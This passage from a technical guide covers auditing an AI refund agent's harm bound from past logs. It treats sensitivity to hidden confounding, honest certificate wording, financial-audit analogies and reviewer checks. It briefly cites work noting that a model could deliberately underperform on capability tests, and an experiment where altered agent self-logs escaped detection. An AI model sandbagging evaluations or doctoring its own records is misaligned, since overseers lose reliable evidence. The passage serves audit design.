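In a simulation with a true Λ of 2, the limits were valid when Ek and colleagues declared 2 or 3, and invalid when they declared 1. At 3 the limits were quite conservative, even with four times as much data. Ek and colleagues also applied the method to survey data on seafood consumption and blood mercury in 1,107 people. Women who ate a lot of seafood had an expected level of about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well under the guideline of 8. But the method could certify only that about 80% of women on a high-seafood diet would stay below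 8 with a Λ of 1, and about 50% with a Λ of 3. For a low-seafood diet, the figure was about 95% at every Λ they declared.

Such results are most informative when harm comes in degrees. With a yes-or-no outcome, the limit can only be "harmless" or "harmful". If the refund auditor set α at 3% and the harmful refunds were split evenly between the two halves, the limit for the next request would be "harmless" at a Λ of 2 but not at 3. The probability averages over possible logs as well as possible requests, so for a company about to process thousands of requests based on one log, it is a weaker guarantee than 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 3%.

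Ek and Zachariah apply the same idea to randomised trials. Randomisation removes confounding, but the people in the trial may differ from those the policy will later affect. The declared factor therefore limits how far the estimated odds of taking part may be wrong. A company that tested its agent in a randomised experiment on volunteers could use this method to extend the result to all its customers. The company would need recorded contexts from those customers, but not their outcomes.

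Jing and Nakahira (2025), in *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics*, use "certificate" differently, for a rule that restricts a system's actions while it runs. In one of their examples, a child might step out from behind a bus as a vehicle passes it. At each step, the rule allows only actions that keep the long-term probability of staying safe above a chosen level. They estimate that probability from old data and adjust for the possibility that whoever controlled the system at the time reacted to things missing from the data.

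Jing and Nakahira's guarantee has no Λ. It allows a hidden variable of any strength, but requires the variable to be independent of everything earlier, given the current recorded state. The adjustment also relies on existing methods for confounded data, which need further information, such as a recorded stand-in for the hidden variable. A refund agent facing a determined fraudster would violate the independence requirement, just as it violates Alvarez and Ferrando's. Jing and Nakahira tested the rule only in numerical simulations.

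An auditor who relies on either kind of guarantee still has to report an assumption, which is the declared Λ for Ek and colleagues' method and the hidden variable's lack of memory for Jing and Nakahira's. Namkoong and colleagues warn that users may trust such bounds too much when there is more confounding than the model allows. For high-risk uses, they recommend confirming the result in a limited live test before wide deployment.

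### The sensitivity entry

A certificate should print at least the curve, the breakdown value, the plausible range with the reason for it, and the joint result. The entry for the refund agent could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Marginal sensitivity model for the single approval decision. Λ covers hidden factors and errors in the propensity of 0.66. |
| Curve, log as supplied | 1.89% at Λ = 1, 2.54% at 2, 3.18% at 3 (95% confidence). |
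| Breakdown value, log as supplied | 2.72. |
| Plausible range | Λ from 1 to 3, fixed before the auditor calculated any harm bound. |
| Reason for the range | The fraud team recalled that referred requests were two to three times as harmful as approved ones. No records or experiment support this. Recorded variables gave no useful comparison, because approval rates did not vary with them. |
| Joint result with instant transfers and missing records | 2.71% at Λ = 1, 3.47% at 2, 4.22% at 3. Breakdown value 1.38 (95% confidence). |
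| Joint result with the label allowance as well | 2.92% at Λ = 1, 3.75% at 2, 4.57% at 3. Breakdown value 1.09 (90% confidence). |
| Result for the 3% limit | Not met across the plausible range. With all allowances, met only if Λ is at most 1.09. |

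## Wording that does not claim more than was checked

An auditor can fill in every entry correctly and still mislead readers with the sentence at the top of the certificate. For the refund agent, that sentence could be "At most 2.92% of requests will end in a harmful refund, which meets the 3% limit." The figure includes the allowances for instant transfers, missing records and wrong labels. But it holds only if there is no hidden confounding, which the auditor could not check, and the true rate is 5.2%.

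Published claims about AI systems often come with too little information for readers to check them. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, examined 61 claims by 12 model developers and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, rated 412 claims from benchmark reports and model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models. Safety claims rated worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Unlike those readers, an auditor writing a certificate knows exactly which checks took place and only has to report them.

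### The condition belongs in the same sentence as the bound

A more accurate sentence for the refund agent would be:

> If every request had the same 66% chance of automatic approval, whatever the operators knew about it, at most 2.92% of requests like those in the log would end in a harmful refund (90% confidence). The auditor could not establish that this assumption is true.

The condition covers both unconfoundedness and the propensity of 0.66, and a reader can judge it without knowing either term. Anyone who has worked with the old system would know whether operators approved requests at random. The next sentence should give the result of a plausible violation: if the referred requests were up to twice as harmful as the approved ones, the bound would be 3.75%, above the limit.

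The auditor has evidence that the rate is at most 2.92% if the condition holds, but no evidence that it does. Leaving the condition out therefore claims more than the evidence supports. Moving it to an appendix has the same effect on anyone who reads only the front page. People also copy single sentences into contracts, slides and approval forms without the appendix. Starting the sentence with the condition makes it harder to omit, because anyone copying the bound alone would have to cut the sentence.

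Financial auditors follow a similar rule. The Irish audit regulator, IAASA, sets it out in *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which covers modified opinions. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts apart from a stated matter. If the problem is missing evidence, the opinion sentence must include the words "except for the possible effects of" that matter, and a separate section must explain it. The standard rules out "subject to" because it is not clear or forceful enough. In an agent certificate, "subject to the assumptions in Appendix B" would also leave it unclear whether anyone had checked those assumptions.

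A certificate usually has too many conditions to fit in one sentence. The sentence should include the unverified conditions whose plausible failure would push the bound over the limit. The sentence above includes "requests like those in the log" because fraudsters may change their behaviour once the new agent is running.

### Sentence patterns for each level

A sentence about a check should name who did it, which records it covered, and what it would have missed. Active verbs help because the passive "labels were checked" could mean that the company checked its own labels.

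| Level | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | [Who] compared [records] with [evidence] and established [claim]. This would not reveal [violation]. | "The auditor matched all 6,600 logged automatic refunds with bank payments. The match does not show who had a right to the money." |
| Partially tested | [Who] tested [claim] on [records] and found no violation. The test would probably have detected [size] but could have missed [violation]. | "The auditor compared approval rates in 200 groups of requests with the operator's figure of 66% and found no difference beyond chance. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a typical deviation of 3.5 percentage points. It would probably have missed an error confined to fewer than 4% of requests." |
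| Assumed (untested) | Nobody tested [claim], although [evidence] would allow it. The bound assumes it. | "Nobody compared the log's early and late months, although it contains the dates. The bound assumes that the harm rate was stable." |
| Assumed (untestable from this log) | [Evidence] cannot show whether [claim] is true. The bound assumes it. | "The log cannot show whether operators used information missing from it. The bound assumes that they did not." |

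Most checks miss several kinds of violation, and the auditor should name the missed kind that could raise the bound most. For example, the bank match can't detect a refund entered a day late, but naming that gap would not be enough, because a late entry would not change the harm rate.

### Phrases that invite false inferences

| Phrase | What a reader may infer | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "No confounding was found." | Someone looked for it with a test that would probably have found it. | "Nobody tested for unrecorded influences on approvals, and the log cannot reveal them." |
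| "Assumptions were validated." | The auditor confirmed every condition. | "The auditor verified the logged actions, partially tested the propensities, and assumed that no unrecorded information influenced approvals." |
| "Overlap confirmed." | The log contains enough evidence about everything the agent might do. | "The old system could have approved any of the 10,000 logged requests, if the recorded 66% is right. It never paid by instant transfer, so the bound counts all such payments as harmful." |
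| "Certified safe." | The agent does no harm of any kind, now or later. | "The bound covers refunds to people with no right to them, on requests like those in the log. The auditor did not examine other harms." |

"No confounding was found" would be literally true of the refund log, since nobody looked. It can mislead even after a real test. In the earlier example of a fraud flag based mostly on suspicious devices, comparing customers' past complaints had only a 14% chance of exposing the flag. The test would therefore pass 86% of the time with the flag and 95% of the time without any confounding. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should, after a pass, still put the chance of confounding at

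$$\frac{0.86}{0.86+0.95} \approx 48\%.$$

A pass on such a test is almost worthless, but the same phrase would describe a pass on a test that detects the flag every time.

"Assumptions were validated" gives a single verdict on conditions backed by very different evidence. A reader can't tell whether the auditor investigated 1,500 refunds or asked the head of refunds a question. "Overlap confirmed" is similarly unclear because it could mean only that no propensity was zero. A log can meet that requirement and still leave eight usable runs out of 10,000, as the earlier examples of 20-step runs showed.

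"Certified safe" is the hardest phrase to correct, because "safe" could cover any kind of harm, and the refund auditor checked only one. An agent that never paid a fraudster could still reveal customers' bank details or refuse refunds to people who were owed them. If a company wants a short phrase for its website, "harmful-refund rate audited from past logs" is accurate.

### What financial auditing offers

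Financial auditors have long had to describe incomplete evidence, and their standards prescribe much of the wording. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2013) defines two levels of assurance for subjects other than past financial accounts. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively, for example that a report meets its criteria in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states only that they found nothing to suggest that the report is materially wrong.

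That second form resembles "no confounding was found", but the standard also requires the auditor to summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a full engagement would have given. A partially tested condition needs a similar summary and a similar statement about assurance. The standard also allows separate conclusions about different parts of a subject, each with its own level of assurance, which is a good precedent for giving each condition of a certificate its own level.

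Neither level fits an assumed condition. Even limited assurance has to raise readers' confidence by more than a trivial amount, and no procedure on the refund log can do that for unconfoundedness. The closer equivalent is a *scope limitation*, which means that the auditor could not get enough evidence. IAASA sets out what follows from missing evidence and from known errors:

| Problem | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
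|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An effect is pervasive if, for example, it isn't confined to specific items or could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts. Hidden confounding affects the entire refund bound and could raise it to 4.57% within the plausible range, so the equivalent in auditing is a disclaimer, in which the auditor states that they express no opinion and explains why. For the refund agent, it could read: "The auditor does not certify that the harm rate is below 3%, because the available evidence cannot show whether operators used unrecorded information." Most readers would find this clearer than "met only if Λ is at most 1.09".

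Unlike a disclaimer, limited assurance is still a conclusion. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Supplemental Guidance* (2025), a set of model reports on companies' sustainability statements, includes a limited-assurance report in which the auditor disclaims a conclusion.

IAASA also requires the auditor to give the reasons for missing evidence. Its examples distinguish destroyed records from checks that management prevented. The auditor must ask management to remove any limit that is likely to force a modified opinion and, if management refuses, look for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where possible and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The refund company had already retired its old screens when the audit began, but it also chose not to run a randomised comparison. The certificate should state that the company declined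 to run one, because "No experiment was possible" would be false.

Some differences matter when borrowing this language:

- **Numbers.** IAASB notes that a level of assurance usually can't be quantified. An agent certificate does have a number, but the 90% or 95% covers only sampling error and sampled checks. Writing "reasonable assurance (95%)" would wrongly extend that number to the untested conditions.
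- **Effort.** Limited assurance becomes reasonable assurance if the auditor does more work. More work on the same log would not make unconfoundedness any less of an assumption.
- **Combined uncertainties.** Under IAASA's standard, an auditor with good evidence on each of several uncertainties can still disclaim an opinion because of how they might interact, but only in "extremely rare circumstances". For agent certificates, the interaction is common and often calculable. In the refund case, three violations that were harmless separately raised the bound to 3.09% together.
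- **Time.** An audit of annual accounts is about a year that has ended, whereas the certificate predicts what an agent will do.

### A bias audit under Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires yearly bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring or promotion, with a public summary of the results. The auditing firm BABL AI wrote one such summary, *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* (2024), for a system that flags job applicants who may have cheated on a coding test. BABL AI concluded that HackerRank's bias testing and results met the audit's criteria in all material respects.

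The opinion sentence is careful to cover only HackerRank's testing, gives a date, and doesn't claim that the system treats groups equally. A separate list of out-of-scope items includes certifying that the system is "bias-free". The conclusions table, however, reads "Overall PASS". The auditor found that the company had tested for bias in an acceptable way, but someone who hears that the system passed a bias audit will probably think it was found to be unbiased.

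The main limitation is the data. HackerRank had no record of applicants' sex or race, so it inferred both from their names. BABL AI discloses this and the limited amount and quality of the data under the heading "Emphasis of Matter", and adds that its opinion is not modified.

Inferring group labels from names can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose two equally large groups pass the screening at rates of 90% and 70%. The impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.78. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact under US federal guidelines. If inferring groups from names misclassified a random 20% of each group, the measured rates would be 86% and 74%, and the ratio would rise to 0.86. These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of HackerRank's errors. BABL AI's criteria require errors from inferred labels to carry through to the impact ratios.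 It rated that criterion a pass, but the published tables contain no margins of error.

The emphasis of matter is still defensible. The IAASB allows one for a disclosed matter that is fundamental to understanding a report but does not change the conclusion. BABL AI's conclusion is that the testing met its criteria, and those criteria permit inferred labels if the company justifies them. An emphasis of matter would be wrong for hidden confounding in the refund certificate, because hidden confounding affects whether the bound is true and so has to modify the conclusion.

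The summary publishes its group sizes and rates, so readers can check the arithmetic, but some of the figures are inconsistent. The combined sex and race table lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, while the table for race alone lists only 1,070 Black applicants in total. The rows for White and Asian applicants also seem to be swapped in the combined table. The impact ratio for Black applicants is printed as 0.866, but the published rates of 0.762 and 0.860 give 0.886. These may be copying errors on HackerRank's help site rather than mistakes in the audit, and none of the corrections I can make from the published rates lowers a ratio below 0.8.

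The dates also matter because the criteria ask for testing within a year before the audit began, or a justification. HackerRank ran its test in May 2023 on data from November 2022 to February 2023, and BABL AI signed in July 2024, but the summary gives no start date for the audit. A statement with all the important information could read: "In May 2023, HackerRank tested the system on 5,181 applicants whose race it inferred from their names, and the selection rates of the main groups ranged from 76% to 86%. BABL AI inspected samples of the data and observed parts of the analysis. Wrongly inferred labels could have hidden a larger difference."

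### What the confidence figure does not mean

Readers may mistake the confidence level for the share of issued certificates that are correct, which can be far lower. Haroon and Fleming (2026) measured this difference in *Certified Safety Curation*.

Their method selects training data for an agent from a pool of recorded runs. A learned score ranks the runs by apparent safety, and a statistical test on 200 randomly drawn, labelled runs decides whether the top-ranked ones are clean enough. The method certifies a selection if it can conclude that at most 25% of the runs in it are unsafe, and otherwise refuses. The guarantee is

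$$\Pr(\text{certificate issued and false}) \le \delta,$$

with δ set at 10%. The probability is over the random draw of the labelled runs, including draws that end in a refusal. Someone holding a certificate needs a different probability:

$$\Pr(\text{false} \mid \text{issued}) = \frac{\Pr(\text{issued and false})}{\Pr(\text{issued})} \le \frac{\delta}{\Pr(\text{issued})}.$$

If the method issues a certificate in only 5% of draws, the right-hand side is 2, so the guarantee places no limit on the share of false certificates.

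Haroon and Fleming repeated the draw 2,000 times for each of 14 simulated control tasks, with several versions of the score and several sample sizes. The guarantee held in all of these settings, and the highest rate of false certificates over all draws was 7.8%. The table shows some of the results for 200 labels.

| Task | Draws ending in a certificate | Draws ending in a false certificate | Share of certificates that were false |
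|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 49% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| PointGoal1 | 65% | 4.3% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 4.7% | 20% |
| PointGoal2 | 5% | 4.7% | 100% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

On PointGoal2 and Ant, no selection the method could choose was clean enough, so every certificate it issued was false. The guarantee only kept those certificates rare. Haroon and Fleming say the share of false certificates ranged from 7% to nearly 100%, but in their own results it was between 0% and 3% on three tasks. They suggest reporting the estimated chance of getting a certificate alongside the certificate, although that estimate was too high on tasks where certificates were rare, which is where readers most need it.

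The same thing can happen with harm bounds. Suppose 1,000 agents apply for a certificate with a 3% limit. 900 have a harm rate just above 3%, and 100 have a rate far below it. If the bound fails 5% of the time, about 45 of the first group get a certificate, as do nearly all of the second. About 31% of the certificates (45 of 145) are then false, even if every other condition holds. An operator can also keep applying with new logs. With 14 independent logs, an agent just above the limit has a 51% chance of passing at least once. The certificate should give the number of earlier attempts, and name the operator as the source if the auditor can't check that number.

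For a single 95% bound, the auditor can accurately write, "If the stated conditions hold, this method gives a bound at or above the true harm rate for about 95% of logs collected in the same way." The auditor should not write that the agent is 95% safe, that the certificate is 95% likely to be right, or that the conditions hold with 95% confidence.

The certificate must also name what it covers. Haroon and Fleming certify the training data and state that this doesn't bound the resulting agent's behaviour. In one of their comparisons, agents trained only on runs within the safety budget still exceeded it on average in three of 20 tasks. The phrase "trained on certified data" would be true of an agent whose data had passed, but many readers would take it to mean that the agent itself was certified.

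### Whether "verified" lends too much authority

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that current cryptographic and statistical methods for checking AI developers' claims under limited access rely on unexamined assumptions, and that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, which leads to misplaced trust. Their objection applies to an offline certificate because it is a statistical check under limited access. The refund agent's entries use "verified" correctly all six times, yet the agent's true harm rate is well above the limit.

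The usual reply is that a label must always state what was checked. "Actions: verified" suggests that the agent's actions are fine, whereas "Logged payments match the bank statements" is hard to misread. The certificate must also list every condition that the proof uses, so an operator can't report a dozen easier checks and leave out unconfoundedness.

This reply works for people who read the scope, but not for those who only count the ticks. To limit that risk, IAASA bars an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole from giving a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report under the same accounting rules. Unless the law requires it, the auditor must also leave out the usual section on other key matters, because it could make the accounts seem more credible than they should. Likewise, when an auditor declines to certify an agent, the front page should contain only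 the refusal and its reasons. The verified entries can go in the technical part for whoever repairs the audit.

The auditor can also test whether a particular wording works. The systematic review mentioned earlier covered misreadings of statistical results in general, not of AI certificates. Before signing, the auditor could show the front page to 20 people like those who will rely on it and ask them whether anyone checked for unrecorded influences on approvals, and what would happen to the bound if there were some. If all 20 answer correctly and are a fair sample, then with 95% confidence at most about 14% of such readers would get it wrong. If several answer incorrectly, the sentence needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

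## A complete certificate and how to review one

The refund agent's entries for overlap, the log, unconfoundedness and sensitivity belong in one document under one headline. The worksheet in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suits this purpose. Its worked example starts with the loose claim that a person approves every external email and narrows it to emails with attachments, in one month, under one version of a written policy. The worksheet lists who writes each record, and the auditor sets the decision rule before reading any records. The worksheet's last two fields are for gaps and for what no record could show.

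### The certificate

The versions and dates below are fictional, like the rest of the case. The auditor does not know about the fraud flag.

> The evidence does not show that the agent meets the 3% limit on harmful refunds. At most 2.92% of requests like those in the log would end in a harmful refund (90% confidence), assuming that every request had the same 66% chance of automatic approval, whatever the operators knew about it, and that each harmful refund went to a different fraudster. The auditor could not establish either assumption. If the requests sent to a human were up to twice as harmful as the approved ones, the bound would be 3.75%.

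| Scope | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent 1.0, with its instructions and tools as of 14 September 2026. It approves every request and pays at most 0.5% of them by instant transfer. |
| Log | 10,000 requests that refund system 4.2 and its operators handled from 1 March to 31 May 2026. |
| Population | Requests made through the company's web form, not by phone. |
| Harm | A refund to someone with no right to it, as known 90 days after payment. |
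| Limit | 3%, fixed in writing on 1 June 2026, before the auditor received the log. |
| Earlier attempts | None, according to the company. |
| Signature | A named auditor, paid by the company, on 14 September 2026. |

| Sub-claim | Level | Evidence | What would have escaped | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old system could have approved every logged request. | Partially tested | Calculation from the 66%, and approvals in all 200 groups | A small kind of request, within a group, that it never approved | None |
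| The agent pays at most 0.5% of requests by instant transfer. | Verified | Auditor's test of the software cap | A payment route that bypasses the cap | 0.5 points |
| Exactly 20 of 10,020 requests are missing. | Verified | Web host's list | Requests missing from both lists | 0.3 points |
| The logged contexts are correct. | Verified | Web host's copies and a dated database backup | Information on the operators' screens that neither source contains | None |
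| The logged actions are correct. | Verified | Bank statements and the support desk's list | Whether the program or an operator made the choice | None |
| At most 0.2% of "harmless" labels are wrong. | Verified (95% confidence) | 1,500 labels investigated, no errors | Harm that appears after 90 days | 0.2 points |
| The 66% is correct. | Partially tested | Approval rates in 200 groups. 80% chance of detecting a typical deviation of 3.5 points. | Errors confined to fewer than 4% of requests | None (see Λ) |
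| No unrecorded information influenced approvals. | Assumed (untestable from this log) | None. The head of refunds made a statement that the auditor could not check. | Any such influence | None (see Λ) |
| Each harmful refund went to a different fraudster. | Partially tested | No two requests share a customer account or bank details. | One person with several accounts | None |
| The harm rate was stable during the log. | Assumed (untested) | None | Any trend | None |
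| Future requests will resemble the logged ones. | Assumed (untestable from this log) | None | Any change | None |

**Joint sensitivity result.** At 90% confidence, the bound is 2.92% at Λ = 1, 3.75% at Λ = 2 and 4.57% at Λ = 3. It reaches the limit at Λ = 1.09. The auditor fixed the range of Λ from 1 to 3 on 8 June 2026, before calculating any bound. The range is based only on the fraud team's recollection.

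The certificate is **void** if the company changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, raises the cap, accepts requests through a new channel, or learns that operators used information the log does not contain. It expires on 14 March 2027.

Two items differ from the separate entries. The overlap entry listed the logged requests as verified on condition that the 66% was right. The auditor has only partially tested that figure, so a calculation based on it can't be rated higher than that. The headline also has a second assumption, because the bound is only 0.08 percentage points below the limit. If the harmful refunds came in pairs, each from one fraudster, the allowance for sampling error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and the bound would be 3.04%.

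### A misleading version from the same numbers

The entries in the left column together form a second certificate that the company might prefer. The right column shows where it differs from the first.

| Misleading certificate | Difference |
|---|---|
| "Safety certificate for the refund agent" | The auditor examined one kind of harm, for one version of the agent. |
| "With 95% confidence, at most 1.90% of requests end in a harmful refund, well below the 3% limit." | The figure leaves out requests paid by instant transfer, the 20 missing requests and the allowance for wrong labels. The sentence also has no conditions. |
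| "An independent auditor checked nine conditions, and all nine passed." | Five are verified and three partially tested. The ninth is the statement by the head of refunds. The two conditions about stability are missing. |
| "Tests in 200 groups found no errors in the approval probabilities." | The tests would probably have missed errors confined to fewer than 4% of requests. |
| "The auditor verified with the head of refunds that operators saw only the logged fields." | The auditor asked, but could not check the answer. |
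| "The bound stays below 3% for all plausible hidden factors (Λ up to 2.5)." | The range fixed in advance went up to 3. This one stops just short of 2.72, where the bound from the log as supplied reaches the limit. With all allowances, it does so at 1.09. |
| (No expiry date and no list of events that void it) | A reader could apply the certificate to next year's agent. |

Every number in the left column comes from a correct calculation, so a reviewer who only repeated the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

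### How levels combine into a verdict

The proof behind the bound needs all its conditions at once. If $C_1, \dots, C_k$ are the conditions, then

$$P(C_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } C_k) \;\le\; \min_j P(C_j),$$

because all of them can hold only when each one does. The conclusion is therefore no better supported than its weakest necessary condition, and it may be worse. Nine conditions that are each 95% likely would all hold about 63% of the time if they were independent, and possibly as rarely as 55%.

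Averaging the levels hides this. Nine of the refund agent's eleven sub-claims concern the logged period. With two points for "verified", one for "partially tested" and none for "assumed", these nine score 13 out of 18, or 72%. If the auditor split "the logged contexts are correct" into five rows, one for each field, the score would rise to 81% without any new evidence, while the lowest level would still be "assumed".

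Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the same rule for a different purpose. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, on whether the auditor's software shares components with the agent's, and on how hard the evidence is to falsify. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm that audits an agent with a model from the agent's own family could be graded 2, 0 and 2. In their calculations, such an audit exposes 90% of the faults in which an operator rewrites the log, but only 8.9% of each of three other kinds. Anyone trying to deceive the auditor would pick one of those three. The percentages follow from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from measurements. They acknowledge that taking the minimum works only if equal grades mean comparable strength. The levels in a certificate come fairly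 close to meeting this condition, because they are all based on whether the evidence would have differed.

Shekhar and Howard turn each kind of evidence into a 1 or a 0 and multiply the results, so a single 0 blocks a launch. But if no later data exist to test whether a result lasts, their algorithm enters a 1 as a placeholder and records that the evidence is missing. In a certificate, that placeholder would count an untested condition as passed.

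To reach a verdict, the auditor first removes the conditions that the bound no longer needs. A weaker true condition with an allowance can replace a false one, as "exactly 20 requests are missing" replaced "no requests are missing". A condition is also unnecessary if the allowance covers its worst case, as it does for instant transfers.

The rule, applied literally to all the remaining conditions, would give every certificate the level "assumed", because nobody can verify that future requests will resemble past ones. The auditor should therefore report the lowest level among the conditions about the logged period and list separately the events that would end the certificate's validity. For the refund agent, the lowest level for the logged period is still "assumed". That assumption is also decisive, meaning that a plausible violation of it pushes the joint bound past the limit, so the verdict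 is "not established". *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) points out that an inconclusive result from its own method does not by itself show that a policy is unsafe.

### Three policies for issuing certificates

An auditor, or the regulator who sets the rules, needs a policy for cases where a decisive condition is only assumed. The strictest policy is to refuse the certificate. A proposal by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports this. *Declare and Justify* argues that regulation should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind tests for dangerous capabilities in AI models, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the assumptions are not published or the justifications are inadequate, development and certain deployments should not continue. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would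 have to hold with very high probability.

Barnett and Thiergart discuss the assumption that evaluators have drawn out everything a model can do. They think it may be justifiable when the concern is misuse by people, because evaluators can get access that the public lacks, such as to versions without safety training. They see no clear way to justify it for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, since the model could deliberately underperform. They would still run the tests, because the results are useful, but would not let anyone cite them as evidence of safety unless the assumption is justified.

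The proposal requires justification as well as disclosure. The refund certificate *declares* that operators might have used unrecorded information, but its only *justification* for assuming they didn't is a statement nobody could check. Under this policy the auditor would refuse the certificate, and would be right to, because the true harm rate is 5.2%. But unconfoundedness can almost never be tested from a log that nobody randomised, so strict refusal would rule out most offline certificates and leave only live trials, with the harm they cause. Barnett and Thiergart also let the reviewing experts decide what counts as adequate.

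A conditional certificate lets readers check its assumptions against what they know. Someone who had worked with the old refund system would recognise the first assumption in the headline as false. The company can also respond to "not established" by limiting the agent to small refunds, whereas a bare refusal gives it less information to act on. But many readers can't judge the condition, and the company has a reason to leave it out when quoting the result.

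The remaining policy is to certify only above a preset breakdown value, such as a Λ of 3. Operators then know in advance what they have to achieve, and auditors can't lower the standard for a client. But the outcome depends on the threshold and on which breakdown value the auditor compares with it. With a threshold of 2.5, the refund agent would pass on the log as supplied (2.72) but fail on the joint result (1.09). Even a threshold of 3 on the joint result could allow a false certificate, since the referred requests were actually 7.4 times as harmful as the approved ones. To reach a joint breakdown value of 8, the agent would need an upper bound of about 0.74% on harm among approved requests, less than a third of the actual 2.42%.

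*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends matching the required evidence to how severe the possible errors are, whether they are reversible, and what alternatives exist. This is a sensible way to choose between the first two policies. A wrongly paid refund costs a company money, so a conditional certificate is defensible if the company limits its losses while it collects better evidence. For an agent that could delete hospital records, refusal is the better default. A preset breakdown value is useful as an extra requirement, but it depends too much on guesswork to replace the other two policies.

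### What would raise a level, and what it costs

Each low level in the certificate points to evidence that somebody could collect. The easiest measures work only while the old system is still running. This supports the approach in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which calls for outside reviewers to assess a system at several points in its life and includes recommendations for improvement in its report template.

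| Measure | What it can raise | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log everything the program and its operators saw | Unconfoundedness, to verified if the program also chose at random and nobody overrode it | Storage and privacy protection. For the refund system, one extra field. |
| Record each probability and random seed at the moment of the draw | Propensities, to verified | A few bytes per decision |
| Have another team keep a second log | Completeness and actions, to verified | A gateway that every action must pass |
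| Approve a random tenth of requests | Unconfoundedness, to verified for that tenth | Up to about 41 extra harmful refunds in three months |
| Run the new agent on a random tenth of requests | Replaces the conditions on overlap, propensities and confounding | Similar harm, plus any from instant transfers |

The second log matters because an agent's own records are weak evidence that nothing is missing from them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment from *Hearsay* (2026) in which someone altered the log that an agent's software kept about itself, omitting some events and inventing others. Linking the entries with tamper-evident codes exposed none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them. To limit the loss of privacy, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that the second log contain only the fields the decision rule needs.

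For propensities, Shekhar and Howard suggest 7 to 14 days of "shadow logging", followed by 14 to 28 days of alternating between the old and new policies. During shadow logging, the platform records what the new policy would have done and the probability that a later experiment would assign to it, without changing any live decision. Shadow logging cannot recover the probabilities missing from an old log.

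Only the last two measures settle the question for the refund agent. The old system handled about 10,000 requests in three months, so a random tenth is 1,000. If at most 22 of these led to harmful refunds, the upper bound on the harmful refund rate would be below 3% at the certificate's 90% confidence level. If referred requests were no worse than approved ones, the company could expect about 16 harmful refunds, six more than without the trial, and would pass more than 90% of the time. At the true rate of 5.2%, it could expect 52, about 41 more than without the trial, and would almost certainly fail. The result would take six months, because the trial would run for three months and the last labels are not final until 90 days after payment.

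That is a drawback, but a full launch would cause about 410 extra harmful refunds over the same three months. The trial still would not show how fraudsters would respond to a full launch.

### A reviewer's checks

A reviewer can find most faults without the log, by reading the certificate in this order.

1. **Is every necessary condition listed?** The sign of a fault is a missing row, most often the one about unrecorded influences.
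2. **Does every level have a scope?** "Log: verified", with no dates, version or number of records, is a fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander's rule is "unknown scope is not coverage". They describe a survey of 3,413 web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A digital fingerprint of such a reading is correct, but covers only the start of the page.
3. **Who produced the evidence?** The sign is a "verified" row that relies only on a developer's statement or on records the developer alone controls. Careful reading won't make up for this. In *Hearsay*, examiners who had an agent's records correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but readers did not notice when someone had altered a record.
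4. **Does every passed test have a detectable violation?** "Passed" or "no errors found" without a size is a fault. The reviewer should treat such a row as assumed until the auditor supplies the figure.
5. **Does the headline cover the same cases as the log?** The sign is a count that shrinks between the log and the bound, such as 9,950 requests instead of 10,000, or a phrase like "eligible requests" with no definition. Someone has probably trimmed cases.
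6. **When did the auditor choose the range for Λ?** A range with no date, or one that ends just below the breakdown value, suggests a choice made after the result. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, likewise recommends that evaluators define acceptable results before they run a test.
7. **Do the allowances add up?** The reviewer can recalculate one joint figure. For the refund agent at Λ = 3, it is $2.42\% \times (0.66 + 3 \times 0.34) + 0.5\% = 4.57\%$. A breakdown value that ignores the allowances is a fault.
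8. **Does the verdict follow from the weakest row?** A score, a percentage or a count of passes in its place is a fault. So is evidence for one claim used to support another. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) keeps such claims apart in its ledger for one agent, where the claim that the agent's actions were allowed is "supported", for the reported runs only, and the claim that a built-in check certifies good decisions is "unsupported".

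Software can do part of the review. *EIO-Agents* (2026) describes a record format in which the overall result must equal the most severe individual finding. When someone edited a result from "block" to "pass", three separate checks failed. But software can't determine whether the entries are any good. In tests for *Record Sufficiency*, a format checker rejected every record with a required field deleted, yet accepted one whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all empty. A false record also passes such checks if it is correctly formatted and internally consistent.

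### Reissuing and withdrawing

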